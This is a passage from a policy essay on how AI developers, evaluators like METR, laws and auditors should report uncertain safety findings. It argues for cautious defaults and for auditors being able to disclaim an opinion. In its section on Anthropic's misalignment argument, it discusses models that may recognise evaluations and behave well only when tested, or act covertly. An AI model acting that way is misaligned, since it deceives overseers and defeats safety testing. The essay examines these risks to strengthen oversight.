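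0.1(1 − d) ÷ [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

| | Chance of detection, d | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong test, nothing found** | 90% | 1.1% |
| **Middling test, nothing found** | 50% | 5.3% |
| **Weak test, nothing found** | 10% | 9.1% |
| **No test** | 0% | 10% |

A weak test provides barely more evidence than no test, yet it lets the developer report a result. Someone who reads only "we found no evidence" can't tell whether the test was weak or strong. The useful figure is the chance that the test would detect a problem if there were one, and a developer that doesn't know this figure should admit that too.

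METR's 38 tasks were too few and too easy to settle whether Mythos 5 could automate frontier research, and METR reported the result as inconclusive. It could have written instead that Mythos 5 had shown no ability to automate frontier research on the tasks, but that would have sounded like a limit of the model rather than of the test.

Anthropic's misalignment argument is harder to classify. The company calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects their behavior everywhere, but each of its four supporting claims is weaker. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two sources, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two others, its experience with adversarially designed training processes and the way it trained these models.

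Several pieces of moderate evidence can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested could pass the current alignment assessment, and similar models could have passed earlier ones, so the claims that rest on these assessments may share a weakness. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it thinks, which would undermine its separate claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

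Anthropic deserves credit for these admissions, since readers can use them to find the weak points. It is less clear how much they affected the rating, because a developer can list a limitation without letting it change the conclusion. To show that it took the doubt into account, a developer could give the rating twice, once assuming that its models rarely recognize tests and once assuming that they often do.

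### Evidence that readers can't see

METR had much better access for a second assessment of Anthropic, which covered how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. It saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

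"Plausible" leaves the question open, so the default matters here too. Under the 2025 rule for Claude Opus 4, the model was treated as having reached a threshold if it was unclear whether it had. A company that applied that rule to an early warning would act while the doubt remained, instead of waiting for proof until the warning was no longer early. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in the same August report, which makes it harder for outsiders to track how close its models are to the threshold from one report to the next.

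METR's greater access came with more secrecy. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but the redactions also suit the company commercially.

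METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures partly serve the same purpose as the PCAOB's rule that an auditor must give every substantive reason for a disclaimer. Readers can't check the withheld evidence, but they know roughly where it is and which conclusions depend on it.

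METR reports that much of the withheld material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Some of the doubt facing readers of the published assessment is therefore shared by the experts, and some exists only because the company removed material the experts saw. A reviewer can help by labeling which doubts are which, since the company could clear up the second kind whenever it chose to.

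### What laws and scorecards ask for

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results when they release a new model. Developers set their own thresholds, so the law does not impose a cautious default. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

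The exception protects developers who make honest mistakes, and they need that protection if they are to say anything definite. Because it requires a statement to be both reasonable and made in good faith, it also works as a mild duty to investigate. If a developer sincerely believed its model was harmless but had never tested it, it would be acting in good faith, though a court might not find its statement reasonable. "We found no evidence" is a harder case when the test could not have found any. The statement is true, so the state would have to argue that leaving out the test's limitation made it misleading.

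The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to a cautious default. Companies that sign it agree to build a safety margin into the level of risk they will accept. The margin has to allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests failed to bring out a model's full ability. They also have to explain to regulators why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. Doubt should count against release, because a less certain developer needs a wider margin, but this safeguard is weakened by letting the developer propose the margin.

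The European Commission allowed for good-faith errors mainly by giving developers time. It said that during the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine developers began in August 2026.

Public scorecards can reward candor without legal force. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023. It scores developers on what they disclose, and its first edition had 100 yes-or-no indicators, some about a model's limitations and risks.

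Yes-or-no scoring is awkward for ignorance claims. Suppose one item concerns how often a model helps with dangerous biology. If only a figure earns the point, a developer that never measured this gains nothing by admitting it. If "we have not measured this" also earns the point, a developer could get full marks for transparency while having tested nothing. That score would be accurate as a measure of transparency, but many readers would take it as a sign of safety. A scorecard could avoid this by giving one mark for disclosure and another for having measured. The congressional scorecard for the Pentagon similarly grades a disclaimer above a missing audit but below a clean opinion.

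### The auditors in the White House accord

Leading AI companies agreed to more outside review in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. The White House was also considering whether to make it binding.

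The accord had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

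The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could currently meet the December deadline by signing a contract. None of the five commitments specifies what the auditors must report, whether the public will see it, or whether the auditors may decline to give an opinion.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor might confirm only that a company followed weak rules, much as the conflict minerals audits would have checked only the search.

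Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from a stricter regime, but the question is good. The PCAOB oversees financial auditors and sets rules on their disclaimers, while the December timetable includes no comparable overseer for AI auditors.

Auditors of AI models need to be able to disclaim an opinion more than auditors of most company accounts do, because they often won't be able to tell whether a model is safe. Even METR, with years of practice and unusual access, mostly offered best guesses. An auditor who has to choose between "compliant" and "not compliant" will feel pressure to approve a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, which brings back the permissive default. If the contract lets the auditor answer "we could not determine this", with reasons,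 the company's board would at least have to decide whether to release the model anyway.
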